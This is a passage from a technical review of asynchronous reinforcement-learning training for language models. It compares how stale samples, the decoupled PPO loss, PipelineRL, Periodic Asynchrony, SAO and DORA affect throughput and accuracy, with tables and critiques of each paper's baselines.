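Hilton and colleagues tested the idea on 16 video games by holding each batch of data in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before using it. When they computed ordinary PPO's ratio from a recent policy and ignored the true source of the data, even a short delay made training highly unstable. When they computed it from the behaviour policy, a short delay slowed learning, although this version worked better with very old data. With the decoupled loss, performance fell little until the delay reached about 8 iterations. At their default of 24 updates per iteration, that is a lag of nearly 200 updates, though they used small networks that played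 games.

Hilton and colleagues mainly proposed using a moving average of the weights as the proximal policy. Fu and colleagues considered that too demanding for large reasoning models and used the weights from just before each training step, as Hilton and colleagues had in the delay experiment. With this choice, $u_t$ is 1 for every token at the first of the four updates, so clipping can affect only the other three. With one update per step, there would be no clipping. The loss also does not limit the factor $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which can become very large for old samples. Hilton and colleagues capped the overall ratio at 100 to avoid numerical problems.

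### Accuracy and throughput at each limit

Fu and colleagues varied the limit while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on maths for 250 steps. They used neither a value network nor a KL penalty. The highest lags in the table were calculated assuming that the trainer uses responses in order. The last two columns show average scores across AIME24, AIME25, AMC23 and Math500, on which the starting model averaged 52.3.

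| Limit m, steps | Highest lag k, updates | Throughput, thousand tokens/s | AIME24, ordinary PPO | AIME24, decoupled | Four tests, ordinary PPO | Four tests, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 128.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 269.3 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 356.6 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 61.0 | 62.1 |
| 4 | 19 | 356.6 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 62.2 |
| 8 | 35 | 371.7 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
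| 16 | 67 | 382.4 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 57.0 | 60.9 |
| None | No limit | 396.8 | 34.0 | 36.9 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

With the decoupled loss, accuracy is flat up to m = 4 and then declines slowly, while with ordinary PPO it falls sooner and further. Oddly, ordinary PPO at m = 4 ended well below the starting model, though its runs with older samples did much better. Each setting was run only once, with the same random seed, so the m = 4 run may have collapsed by chance. The decoupled loss is still ahead without that comparison, since its average is 2 to 4 points higher at m = 8, at m = 16 and with no limit.

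Fu and colleagues conclude that even slight staleness can significantly hurt ordinary PPO. Their final scores support this only weakly, because at m = 1 ordinary PPO scored within 0.2 points of the synchronous run on AIME24 and within a point of it on the average. AIME24 has 30 problems, each answered 32 times, and differences of about a point on it are within the noise.

A limit of 8 scores 0.3 to 2.2 points lower than a limit of 4 on all four tests in the table, though they also count it as nearly harmless. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with both limits, the higher limit again scored lower, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, so a small loss at m = 8 looks real. These limits may not carry over to other settings, because the tolerated lag depends on the learning rate η, which was 2 × 10⁻⁵ here, twenty times the rate in Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs.

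Raising the limit from m = 0 to m = 1 doubled throughput, and m = 2 gave 90% of the throughput reached with no limit. Fu and colleagues recommend a large limit for the best throughput, but in this experiment going from 2 to 8 gained only 4%. At m = 2, ordinary PPO was about a point behind on the four-test average, so the decoupled loss was most useful at larger lags, which added little throughput for this workload. A workload with longer delays, such as an agent waiting for its tools, might need those lags.

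Throughput followed the same pattern in a smaller version of the experiment on eight GPUs, rising from 27,100 tokens per second at m = 0 to 47,800 at m = 1 and 52,000 at m = 16. Accuracy showed no clear trend with lag, but the synchronous run had raised AIME24 by only 2.4 points over the starting model, so there was little improvement for old samples to reduce. Runs using RLOO's advantages were about as flat, and Fu and colleagues' suggestion that RLOO tolerates asynchrony slightly better is based on differences of a point or two.

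verl's documentation for its own fully asynchronous mode has a comparable test. This mode limits the proportion of stale samples, and a setting of 1 is roughly equivalent to generating one batch ahead. On a 7-billion-parameter maths model with 128 GPUs, 400 steps took 25.9 hours at a setting of 0, 20.0 at 0.1, 17.3 at 0.3 and 17.4 at 0.5. Part of the first drop comes from letting unfinished responses continue after a weight change, which was off at 0 and on at the other settings. Final accuracy on AIME 2024 was no lower with stale samples (29 to 31%, against 26% at 0). In both systems, then, most of the available time came from a small allowance of old data.

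Even with the decoupled loss, removing AReaL's limit on sample age lowered the four-test average by 3 points. One possible cause is very large weights on individual tokens. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, called advantage staleness. AReaL's loss corrects for how often the old policy chose a token, but the token's advantage still reflects how the old policy finished the response. For example, if the old policy chose a good method but then usually got the algebra wrong, choosing that method gets a low advantage, even though the current policy would get the algebra right.

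Their remedy requires a value network, which estimates the expected reward at each token. The change in this estimate from one token to the next shows where a response went right or wrong. COPC multiplies these changes by clipped importance ratios and adds them up to get an advantage, so parts of the response that the current policy would be unlikely to write count for less. Hu and colleagues report gains of 2.0 points on maths with tools and 2.8 on search over the strongest asynchronous baseline. Their method did worse on both tasks when they removed only the advantage correction, which is more direct evidence that the problem exists.

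### The speed-ups and their baselines

AReaL's best-known figure is a 2.77-fold speed-up over its own synchronous variant, which was slower than verl in every comparison. The table gives both baselines, with scores on AIME24 for maths and LiveCodeBench for code.

| Model and task | verl, hours | Synchronous AReaL, hours | AReaL, hours | Speed-up over verl | Speed-up over synchronous AReaL | Score, synchronous and asynchronous AReaL |
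|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.27 | 2.77 | 42.0 and 42.2 |
| 7B, maths | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.05 | 2.27 | 63.0 and 63.1 |
| 14B, code | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.03 | 2.23 | 56.7 and 58.1 |
| 32B, code | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 61.2 and 61.0 |

The 1.5B run's scores match those of the decoupled run at m = 4 on all four maths tests, so the two are probably the same run. Fu and colleagues estimated the verl times from the throughput of the May 2025 version. The systems in each row used the same number of GPUs, and AReaL used three quarters of its GPUs for generation.

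Verl is the better baseline because someone choosing a synchronous system would choose the faster one. Even against verl, some of AReaL's gain may come from ordinary engineering that a synchronous system could also use. For example, AReaL packs responses of different lengths into training batches by their token count, which raised training throughput by about 30% over a standard method.

The scores in the table show no loss from asynchrony, but on AIME25 the asynchronous 7B model scored 47.3 and the synchronous one scored 50.0. With one run each and 30 problems, the difference could be chance, but it is larger than any in the table and goes against the paper's claim that asynchronous training matches or improves performance.

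Verl's own asynchronous mode gives some outside support for speed-ups of this size. On 128 GPUs it cut the time for 400 steps from 40.8 hours to 17.4, a speed-up of 2.35 over a synchronous run that used all its GPUs for both generation and training. On 64 GPUs the speed-up was 1.92, and the synchronous run took 41.5 hours, so doubling the hardware saved less than an hour of synchronous training. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that AReaL's throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 512, while verl's typically did not.

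### The cost of the proximal probabilities

The decoupled loss needs the proximal policy's probability for every token in the batch. AReaL computes these probabilities with an extra forward pass through the model at the start of each training step. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a forward and backward pass together take three times as much compute as a forward pass alone. When the trainer uses each response once, the extra pass therefore adds about a third to the trainer's compute.

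Timings from verl's synchronous runs agree with that estimate. A similar pass in these runs, which computes the old policy's probabilities, took 108 seconds per step on 32 GPUs, compared with 314 seconds for the updates. That was 14% of the whole step, and the share was 15% on 128 GPUs. In an asynchronous system, the pass lengthens the run only if the learner is the bottleneck. Verl's asynchronous mode skips the pass by default and uses the probabilities that the generation engine recorded, so the behaviour policy again serves in both roles. AReaL's results at m = 1 suggest that this is fairly safe for the slight staleness verl recommends.

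Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, keep the decoupled loss but estimate the proximal probability from two numbers that the trainer already has:

$$\log\pi_{\text{prox}}=\alpha\log\pi_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_\theta$$

The coefficient α is 1 divided by the sample's lag in training steps, or 1 if the sample is fresh. For the token in the earlier example, a lag of four steps gives α = 0.25 and an estimated proximal probability of 0.291, close to the true 0.30. The decoupled ratio is then 1.13, so the update isn't clipped. At a lag of one step, α is 1, the estimate equals the behaviour policy's probability, and the loss is the ordinary PPO loss.

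Li and colleagues ran it inside AReaL on two maths tasks, with four updates per step.

| Model and data | Method | Hours | Final reward on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | Synchronous GRPO | 2.36 | 0.793 |
| | Asynchronous, extra pass | 1.82 | 0.797 |
| | Asynchronous, A-3PO | 1.53 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3 8B, DAPO-Math-17k | Synchronous GRPO | 26.15 | 0.443 |
| | Asynchronous, extra pass | 16.10 | 0.627 |
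| | Asynchronous, A-3PO | 14.54 | 0.623 |

The paper's headline 1.8-fold speed-up is over synchronous GRPO, so most of it comes from asynchronous training. Runs with the approximation were 1.19 and 1.11 times as fast as runs with the extra pass, at about the same reward.

The weak synchronous result on the 8B model is hard to explain. Li and colleagues credit the decoupled loss for the asynchronous runs' lead, but the decoupled loss is the same as the ordinary one when samples are fresh, because the behaviour and proximal policies coincide. The loss alone therefore shouldn't put a synchronous run 18 points behind. The cause seems more likely to be a fault in the baseline, or a difference between the probabilities that the generation and training software compute for the same weights.

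Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, object that interpolation doesn't recover any real policy. They prove that interpolation only changes the clipping limits on the ordinary ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. A-3PO's decoupled ratio is the ordinary ratio raised to the power α, so with ε = 0.2, clipping the decoupled ratio is the same as clipping the ordinary ratio at 0.41 and 2.07 for a lag of four steps, and at 0.17 and 4.30 for a lag of eight.

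A-3PO is therefore ordinary PPO with a clipping range that widens as samples age. Its ratio does not depend on when a token's probability changed. If the probability had stayed at 0.20 until the present step and then jumped to 0.33, the true decoupled ratio would be 1.65 and clipping would block the update. A-3PO would still compute 1.13 and allow the update.

This also weakens the stability argument for A-3PO. Li and colleagues prove that the decoupled ratio approaches 1 as the lag grows, and they observe smaller importance weights and fewer clipped tokens than with the extra pass. But both methods give a token that passes the clip the same total weight, which is the ordinary ratio. Interpolation only changes how that weight is split between the two factors, and at a lag of one step the first factor is 1 by construction. The similar final rewards are better evidence that the approximation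 is good enough in practice, at least with responses of up to 2,048 tokens.

Guan and colleagues would prefer to have the probabilities that the training software computes with the exact model version that generated each token. Comparing these with the generation engine's probabilities isolates the numerical difference between the two programs, while AReaL's factor $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$ mixes that difference with the effect of sample age. They describe three ways to get these probabilities. The system can save old copies of the weights and reload them, which requires extra memory and data transfer. It can compute the probabilities with a separate model, which takes GPUs from other work. Or it can stop generation before each update and compute them while the old weights are still loaded, which brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training was meant to remove.

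If clipping is then also centred on the old version, as in their formula, the problem that Hilton and colleagues identified returns. For everyday use, Guan and colleagues adopt a modified moving average of the weights as the proximal policy, close to Hilton and colleagues' original proposal, and report gains in both training speed and performance. They say it adds no extra system overhead, which is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' view that a moving average is prohibitively resource-intensive, or with the 30% that it added to PPO's computation in the video-game experiments. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains a language model to teach, still uses AReaL's simpler choice, taking the weights from immediately before each update as its proximal policy.

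## Reducing waiting while keeping samples fresh

In AReaL's experiments, raising the lag limit soon stopped saving much time, and removing it lowered accuracy. Three other designs reduce idle time more directly. PipelineRL updates the generator's weights in the middle of a response, and its developers estimate that it reached a given reward about twice as fast as a system that alternates between generation and training. Periodic Asynchrony trains on each response as it arrives but changes the weights only at the end of the batch, so its samples have no lag. Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization drops GRPO's groups, so no response has to wait for others to the same prompt. It scored higher than GRPO on long agent tasks, but its developers published no timings.

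### New weights in the middle of a response

A GPU generates text efficiently only when it works on many responses at once. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the throughput of a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 grew almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous responses, up to about 128. When only a few long responses in a batch remain unfinished, every GPU may still be running, but with most of its capacity unused.

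PipelineRL, built by Piché and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), keeps each GPU full by starting a new prompt whenever a response finishes. After every learner update, the generator pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues its unfinished responses. AReaL does this too, but the ServiceNow group studied the resulting samples more closely.

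For example, a generator might start a 1,000-token response under version 10 of the weights and switch to version 11 when it arrives after token 400. If the learner trains on the response at version 12, the first 400 tokens have a lag of 2 and the remaining 600 have a lag of 1. Without the switch, all 1,000 tokens would have a lag of 2.

During generation, the model stores a key vector and a value vector in its attention cache for every earlier token at every layer, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. When version 11 takes over, the cached vectors for the prompt and the first 400 tokens come from version 10. The generator can keep them or recompute them with version 11 in one pass over the existing text. PipelineRL keeps them, because recomputing the cache for every unfinished response after every update would lower throughput. Token 401 is therefore generated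 using version 11's weights with version 10's keys and values, which doesn't exactly match either version.

The behaviour policy of this response is a mixture, and its probability is a product with two parts:

$$\mu(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{400}\pi_{10}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\prod_{t=401}^{1000}\tilde\pi_{11}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The tilde marks version 11 running on the old cache. Importance ratios require the probability each token had when the generator sampled it, so a single version number for the response is not enough. Suppose token 50 had a probability of 0.20 under version 10, would have had 0.25 under version 11, and has 0.26 now. Its ratio is 0.26/0.20 = 1.3, but if the learner used version 11's probabilities for the whole response, it would get 1.04. Even a saved copy of version 11 would not give the exact probabilities for tokens 401 onwards, because it would build a fresh cache. The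 practical solution is to have the generator record each token's log-probability as it samples.

With those records, the learner applies an ordinary policy-gradient step, with a value network for the advantage and the importance ratio capped at 5:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_t\min(5,\rho_t)\,\big(r-V(x,y_{\le t})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

To test the effect of keeping the old cache, Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of 222 updates and replayed the weight swaps, changing the weights about every 64 tokens up to a maximum lag of 32 updates. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting mixture and the newest checkpoint. The mixture was much closer to the newest checkpoint than responses written entirely by the oldest one, partly because the mean lag of a mixed response is only about half its maximum. Keeping the old cache gave only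 slightly higher divergence than recomputing it. The responses had at most 2,048 tokens, so this result may not hold for reasoning traces ten times as long, whose caches can contain vectors from dozens of model versions.

Swapping in new weights during a long response doesn't refresh the tokens already generated. If the longest response takes 300 seconds and the learner makes an update every 20 seconds, the response's first token is at least 15 updates old when the response finishes. Adding training GPUs increases this lag by shortening the time between updates. However, the lag does not climb and reset as it does in semi-online training, and every batch has about the same mixture of old and new tokens.

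### PipelineRL's speed and accuracy

The main experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on 17,000 maths problems for 1,000 updates, with batches of 1,024 responses and η = 10⁻⁶. It used 128 H100 GPUs, 48 to generate text and 80 to train. The baseline alternated between generating s batches and making s updates. A larger s keeps the GPUs fuller, so Piché and colleagues chose s = 32 for the main comparison, the largest value at which the baseline was stable. The run diverged at s = 64, where s × η was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs on maths were still stable at a higher value of 10⁻⁴.

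PipelineRL reached the same reward as the baseline in about half the time because it generated samples about twice as fast. For the same number of samples, its reward was indistinguishable from the baseline's at s = 8 and s = 16, while the baseline at s = 32 eventually fell behind. The model therefore learned as much from mixed-version samples as from moderately fresh ones.

The speed-up of 2 is an estimate, however, because the group never ran the alternating system on all 128 GPUs. They simulated its learning by collecting and shuffling s batches before training on them, and worked out its timing from runs on 32 GPUs, with corrections for the larger number. They believe verl would perform about as well as this baseline, but they did not test it.

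A simulation in the appendix gives a smaller gain for the same maximum lag. With 128 GPUs and response lengths spread evenly up to the limit, PipelineRL was at most 1.57 times as fast as the alternating system. In that case, 44 fully loaded GPUs generated 92% as many tokens per second as all 128 did in the alternating system, which left 84 free to train at the same time. The advantage shrinks when responses all have the same length, or when there are so few GPUs that each is well loaded anyway.

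The experiment also shows how little the maximum lag says about a batch. Some tokens in the PipelineRL run were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates, which is older than anything in the s = 32 run. To measure how far the samples as a whole had drifted from the current policy, the group used the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the $w_i$ are the importance weights of N samples. Fresh samples all have a weight of 1 and give an ESS of 1. If half the weights are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the ESS is 0.8. PipelineRL's ESS stayed close to that of the baseline at s = 8, where no sample is more than 7 updates old, while at s = 16 and s = 32 it fell during training. An average of this kind can hide a small number of very old tokens at the start of long responses, and Piché and colleagues leave open whether those tokens do harm.

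| Model | Math500 | AIME24 | Training samples, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 31.6 | 3.3 | – |
| SimpleRL Zero | 78.2 | 20.0 | 0.82 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | about 82 | about 20 | 8.2 |
| PipelineRL, batch of 1,024 | 81 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| PipelineRL, batch of 4,096 | 84.6 | 19.8 | 6.2 |

Other groups trained SimpleRL Zero and Open Reasoner Zero from the same base model that PipelineRL used, and Open Reasoner Zero was also trained on the same problems. PipelineRL's model has competitive scores, but the training recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of swapping weights. The PipelineRL paper does not report test scores for its own alternating baseline.

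### A comparison with batch-wise updates

In a closer comparison from Meta, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with both schemes. Each update used 768 responses, with η = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The batch-wise runs used the semi-online scheme with s = 1 or 8. In the PipelineRL runs, the learner paused whenever it got a set number of updates, $k_{\max}$, ahead of the generators.

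To compare schemes at any budget, the group fitted a curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved after C GPU-hours:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. PipelineRL improved much more efficiently than batch-wise updating. Limits of 4 and 8 updates worked equally well, and the group adopted 8.

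PipelineRL's effect on the ceiling is less clear. Khatri and colleagues call the two ceilings similar in the main text, but write in an appendix that the choice of scheme also changes the ceiling. Their later experiments favour the first statement. They combined their best settings into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. When they replaced PipelineRL with batch-wise updates at s = 8, the ceiling stayed within 0.02 of the full recipe's, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs.

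The Meta group also gives two reasons for the better efficiency, less idle time and fresher samples. A curve over GPU-hours combines both effects, but Piché and colleagues plotted learning against samples and found no difference between PipelineRL and an interval of 8, so idle time is the likelier explanation. Some of the gain may be specific to the baseline. The Meta group assigned 64 GPUs to generation and 16 to training. If the batch-wise runs alternated between the two jobs with the same split, as the paper's description suggests, one set of GPUs was always waiting, and a system that used the same GPUs for both jobs would have been a stronger competitor.

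Khatri and colleagues then ran the full recipe, with PipelineRL and a limit of 8, for 100,000 GPU-hours and about 7,400 updates. Training stayed stable, and the results followed the curve fitted to the first half of the run. This is by far the longest run on slightly old samples described so far. However, it was a mild test of lag, because the low learning rate makes $k_{\max}$ × η only 4 × 10⁻⁶. That product was almost a hundred times larger in AReaL's maths experiment, where a lag of 19 at η = 2 × 10⁻⁵ did no measurable harm.

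### Overlap within a single batch

PipelineRL still trains on old tokens. Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, propose a way to run generation and training at the same time without any. Their system, developed at the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, makes one update per batch:

1. The system waits until the queue of finished responses is empty, then copies the current weights to the generators.
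2. The generators start on a new batch of prompts, and a background process scores each result and puts it in the queue.
3. The learner takes results from the queue as they arrive, computes their gradients and adds them up, without changing the weights.
4. When the learner has processed the whole batch, it makes one update from the accumulated gradient, and the cycle starts again.

The argument that this is strictly on-policy has two steps. First, every response in the batch comes from the same weights, $\theta_t$, because the system copies them before generation starts and changes them only after the learner has used the last response. Every sample has a lag of 0. Second, the learner sees short responses before long ones, but the gradient of the batch is a sum,

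$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta_t),$$

and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The update is therefore the same as in a synchronous run, apart from rounding. Both steps are sound as long as the learner makes only one update per batch. With four updates per batch, as in AReaL, the later ones would again use slightly old samples, and the short responses would always come first.

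The published algorithm has an error in its loss. It copies the policy's weights to the "old policy" just before each update, so during batch t the old policy holds $\theta_{t-1}$, although $\theta_t$ generated the samples. The importance ratio should be 1, but a token whose probability rose from 0.20 to 0.22 in the previous update gets a ratio of 1.1. If the code follows the algorithm, the samples are on-policy but the loss treats them as one update old. At Lu and Luo's learning rate of 10⁻⁶ the error is probably small, and it would affect their synchronous runs equally. With one update per batch, the learner could omit the old policy.

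In theory, overlapping two stages can at most double the speed. Lu and Luo report throughput in tokens trained per second per device. Because response lengths differed between models, the speed-ups in the table are based on total run times, calculated from throughput and the number of tokens trained. The calculation is based on the assumption that all runs in a row made the same number of updates, which Lu and Luo state for every row except the last.

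| Model and task | Throughput, synchronous | Throughput, asynchronous | Speed-up over own synchronous run | Speed-up over verl | Accuracy, synchronous and asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, competition maths | 100 | 192 | 1.73 | 1.09 | 74.6% and 75.8% |
| 32B, 16K-token context | 26 | 33 | 1.27 | – | 72.5% and 73.8% |
| 32B, 8K-token context | 47 | 77 | 1.64 | 1.41 | 70.0% and 67.5% |
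| 7B, GSM8K | 218 | 438 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 93.0% and 92.3% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 629 | 1,510 | 2.41 | 4.3 | 76.9% and 77.6% |

Lu and Luo's synchronous runs used separate devices for generation and training, so one set was always idle, which again makes verl the better baseline. On the 8B model, the asynchronous run processed 24% more tokens per second than verl but finished only about 9% sooner, because its responses were longer. The large gains over verl on GSM8K come partly from a separate optimisation that processes each prompt once for all its responses. With it, even the synchronous version was about 1.8 times as fast as verl. The 1.5B speedup exceeds the theoretical limit of 2 partly because the two runs divided their GPUs differently.

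The accuracies show no consistent loss, as expected if the updates are the same. The 32B runs lasted only 20 updates, so they test speed more than learning. Lu and Luo also ran AReaL on the 1.5B task, where it scored 68.1%. They suggest that off-policy training may explain the low score, but this seems unlikely because they limited AReaL to a lag of one training step, which did no harm in Fu and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues also reached a reward of 0.797 with AReaL on the same dataset and a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. A difference in configuration is a more plausible cause.

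Some waiting remains in every cycle. The learner is idle until the first results arrive, which with GRPO means a complete group. The generators are idle from when they run out of prompts until the learner has caught up and sent new weights. Each cycle must also wait for its longest response. In the earlier example with a 55-second response, the cycle lasts at least 55 seconds plus the time to train on that response and copy the weights, whereas a system that tolerates some lag could bring that down to 50 seconds. An imbalance between generation and training also limits the speed-up. For the 32B model, it was only 1.27 with 16K-token contexts, but it rose to 1.64 when Lu and Luo halved the context and doubled the number of generators per trainer.

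### Training without groups

The wait for a complete GRPO group can be especially long when agents use tools over many turns. If seven attempts at a coding task take ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the seven finished attempts spend 50 minutes ageing in the sample pool. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) avoids this wait by generating one response per prompt and making it available for training as soon as it finishes.

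With a single response, there is no group average to compare it with. SAO, as they call the method, goes back to a value network like PPO's. If $V_t$ is the network's prediction of the final reward before token t and $r_t$ is the reward, which is zero until the end, the advantage is

$$A_t=\sum_{j\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^{j}\,\delta_{t+j},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Each δ measures how much the prediction changed at one token, and γ and λ set how much later changes count towards earlier tokens. When γ and λ are both 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus $V_t$, so the prediction replaces the group's mean reward.

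In an agent's transcript, the model's text alternates with output from its tools. SAO leaves the tool output out of the calculation and links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. If the predicted reward is 0.6 at the end of a command and 0.3 when the agent begins its next action, δ is −0.3 (with γ = 1). The second prediction depends on the tool's output, so an unlucky result still counts against the command that produced it. SAO therefore removes only part of the environment's randomness, although Hou and colleagues write that it filters this randomness out.

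A poor value network gives poor advantages, so much of the method is meant to make that network more accurate. The group trained it on a large set of examples before reinforcement learning began, then updated it twice for every policy update. They also froze its attention layers, where large gradients had made training unstable. For the policy update, the learner computes importance ratios using the probabilities recorded by the generator, and drops every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, whatever the sign of its advantage. Unlike PPO's clip, this also removes tokens with high ratios and negative advantages. SAO's range was wide, though, from 0.7 to 6 on maths, so a token at five times its original probability would still get five times the weight.

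The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, with up to 128,000 tokens per response. The model could run Python on the maths tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it had up to 300 turns to fix each one. Every batch held 128 responses, which for GRPO meant 16 prompts with 8 responses each. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
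|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO with masking only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 | – |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its row gives the last scores before that. Masking, which removes tokens with extreme ratios, accounts for most of the improvement and also works with groups. SAO scores about 4 points higher than GRPO with masking on each maths test and 2.8 points higher on software bugs. On AIME 2025, 4 points is about one problem, but SAO leads on all five tests, and its lead emerged only after about 400 steps.

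The value network matters a great deal. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8%, no better than the starting model's. When they kept the network but updated it once per policy update instead of twice, accuracy was 95.0%. Partway through training on a separate writing task, they changed which style earned a reward. SAO adjusted quickly, but a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards took longer because that average still reflected the old preference for a while.

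The results don't establish that fresher samples caused the improvement. SAO also gives each token its own advantage, and its batches cover 128 different prompts where GRPO's cover 16. The number of prompts may not matter much, since Khatri and colleagues saw little change when they varied the responses per prompt from 8 to 32 at a fixed batch size, though they didn't test one response per prompt. Hou and colleagues don't report the lag of the samples in each method or how long any run took. SAO saves time by not waiting for groups, but its second large network, updated twice as often as the policy, adds computation and memory. Without timings, we can't tell how much of the saved time this network uses up. Hou and colleagues say that the developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training, but they give no measurements from that run.

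## Which samples become stale, and what else separates generator from learner

In an asynchronous system, the oldest samples tend to be long responses, because they take longer to finish. Hard problems tend to need long responses, so a system that discards its oldest samples may discard the problems it could learn the most from. Even without lag, the generator and the learner can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights because they run different software. In mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many subnetworks, this difference can matter as much as several updates of lag.

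### Whether older responses are worse

Unlike PipelineRL, Meituan's training system DORA lets every response finish under the version of the weights that started it, so several versions generate text side by side on different GPUs. As an old version's responses finish, its GPUs switch to the newest version. The learner starts a training step once it has enough responses, and those that finish later join a later batch. *DORA* counts lag in training steps. In the main configuration, each step contains 16 updates, so a response one step old has a lag k of 16 to 31 updates.

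DORA's developers examined logs from steps 20 to 100 of a training run that allowed responses to be up to three steps old. Fresh responses were correct 58.9% of the time, and responses one step old 55.6%. The gap disappeared when they compared prompts of similar difficulty. Each prompt had 16 responses. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, give the share of prompts in each difficulty band.

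| Responses correct | Pass rate, fresh | Pass rate, one step old | Share of fresh prompts | Share of one-step-old prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 10.93% | 11.27% | 20% | 21% |
| 25–50% | 34.42% | 34.39% | 15% | 19% |
| 50–75% | 60.67% | 60.05% | 19% | 20% |
| Over 75% | 86.55% | 86.55% | 46% | 40% |

The totals differ because the older samples include fewer easy problems. The older samples had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for the fresh ones. A longer response is more likely to be unfinished when the learner completes a step.

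However, the comparison within bands is nearly circular. The developers appear to have measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of its responses that were correct, which is also the quantity they compare. If age made responses worse, the affected prompts would move to a harder band, and the averages within each band would barely change. In a second table, the figure for the lowest band is exactly 6.25% for both ages, which is one correct answer in 16 and the only result above zero that fits in the band. A sound test would sort the prompts by an independent measure, such as the starting model's pass rate.

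The same logs contain better evidence for the developers' explanation. The pass rate on fresh samples rose by only 0.113 points per step, so a model one step older should score about 0.1 points lower on the same problems. The observed gap is about 30 times as large, so the mix of problems is the more likely cause.

The paper concludes that old data causes "zero quality degradation", but how often old samples are correct doesn't determine whether training on them biases the update. Suppose an old version of the model solves a type of problem with algebra nine times in ten and with a diagram otherwise, the current version does the reverse, and each method works half the time. Both versions have a pass rate of 50%, yet nine in ten of the old samples train the learner on a method it now rarely uses.

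The training curves are more direct evidence. Over 100 steps, runs with lag limits of one and three steps stayed close to the synchronous run's reward, but the run with a limit of three improved somewhat more slowly. The developers take this as a reason to control lag. The curves show reward on training problems, and the paper gives no test scores for these runs.

On a 32-billion-parameter model, DORA's training steps were 1.56 times as fast as synchronous ones on 64 GPUs and 1.93 times as fast on 128. The synchronous baseline used every GPU for both generation and training, which makes it fairer than many. However, the timings cover only five steps, from a checkpoint chosen for its long tail of response lengths, with a mean of 2,400 tokens and a maximum of 30,000. The paper's headline speedup of 8.2 times applies only to the part of generation that doesn't overlap with training, which fell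 from 14.9 minutes to 1.8.

DORA was also 1.18 times as fast as a system that changes weights mid-response. That system recomputed its attention cache after every change, which PipelineRL avoids, so DORA's advantage over PipelineRL could be smaller. The developers report two- to fourfold speed-ups with no loss of quality for a production model of about 500 billion parameters, but they publish no quality measurements for that model.

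### Lag from generating and lag from waiting

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* splits a response's mean lag into the part it gains during generation and the part it gains while waiting in the pool:

$$\bar k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)\;+\;(j-c)$$

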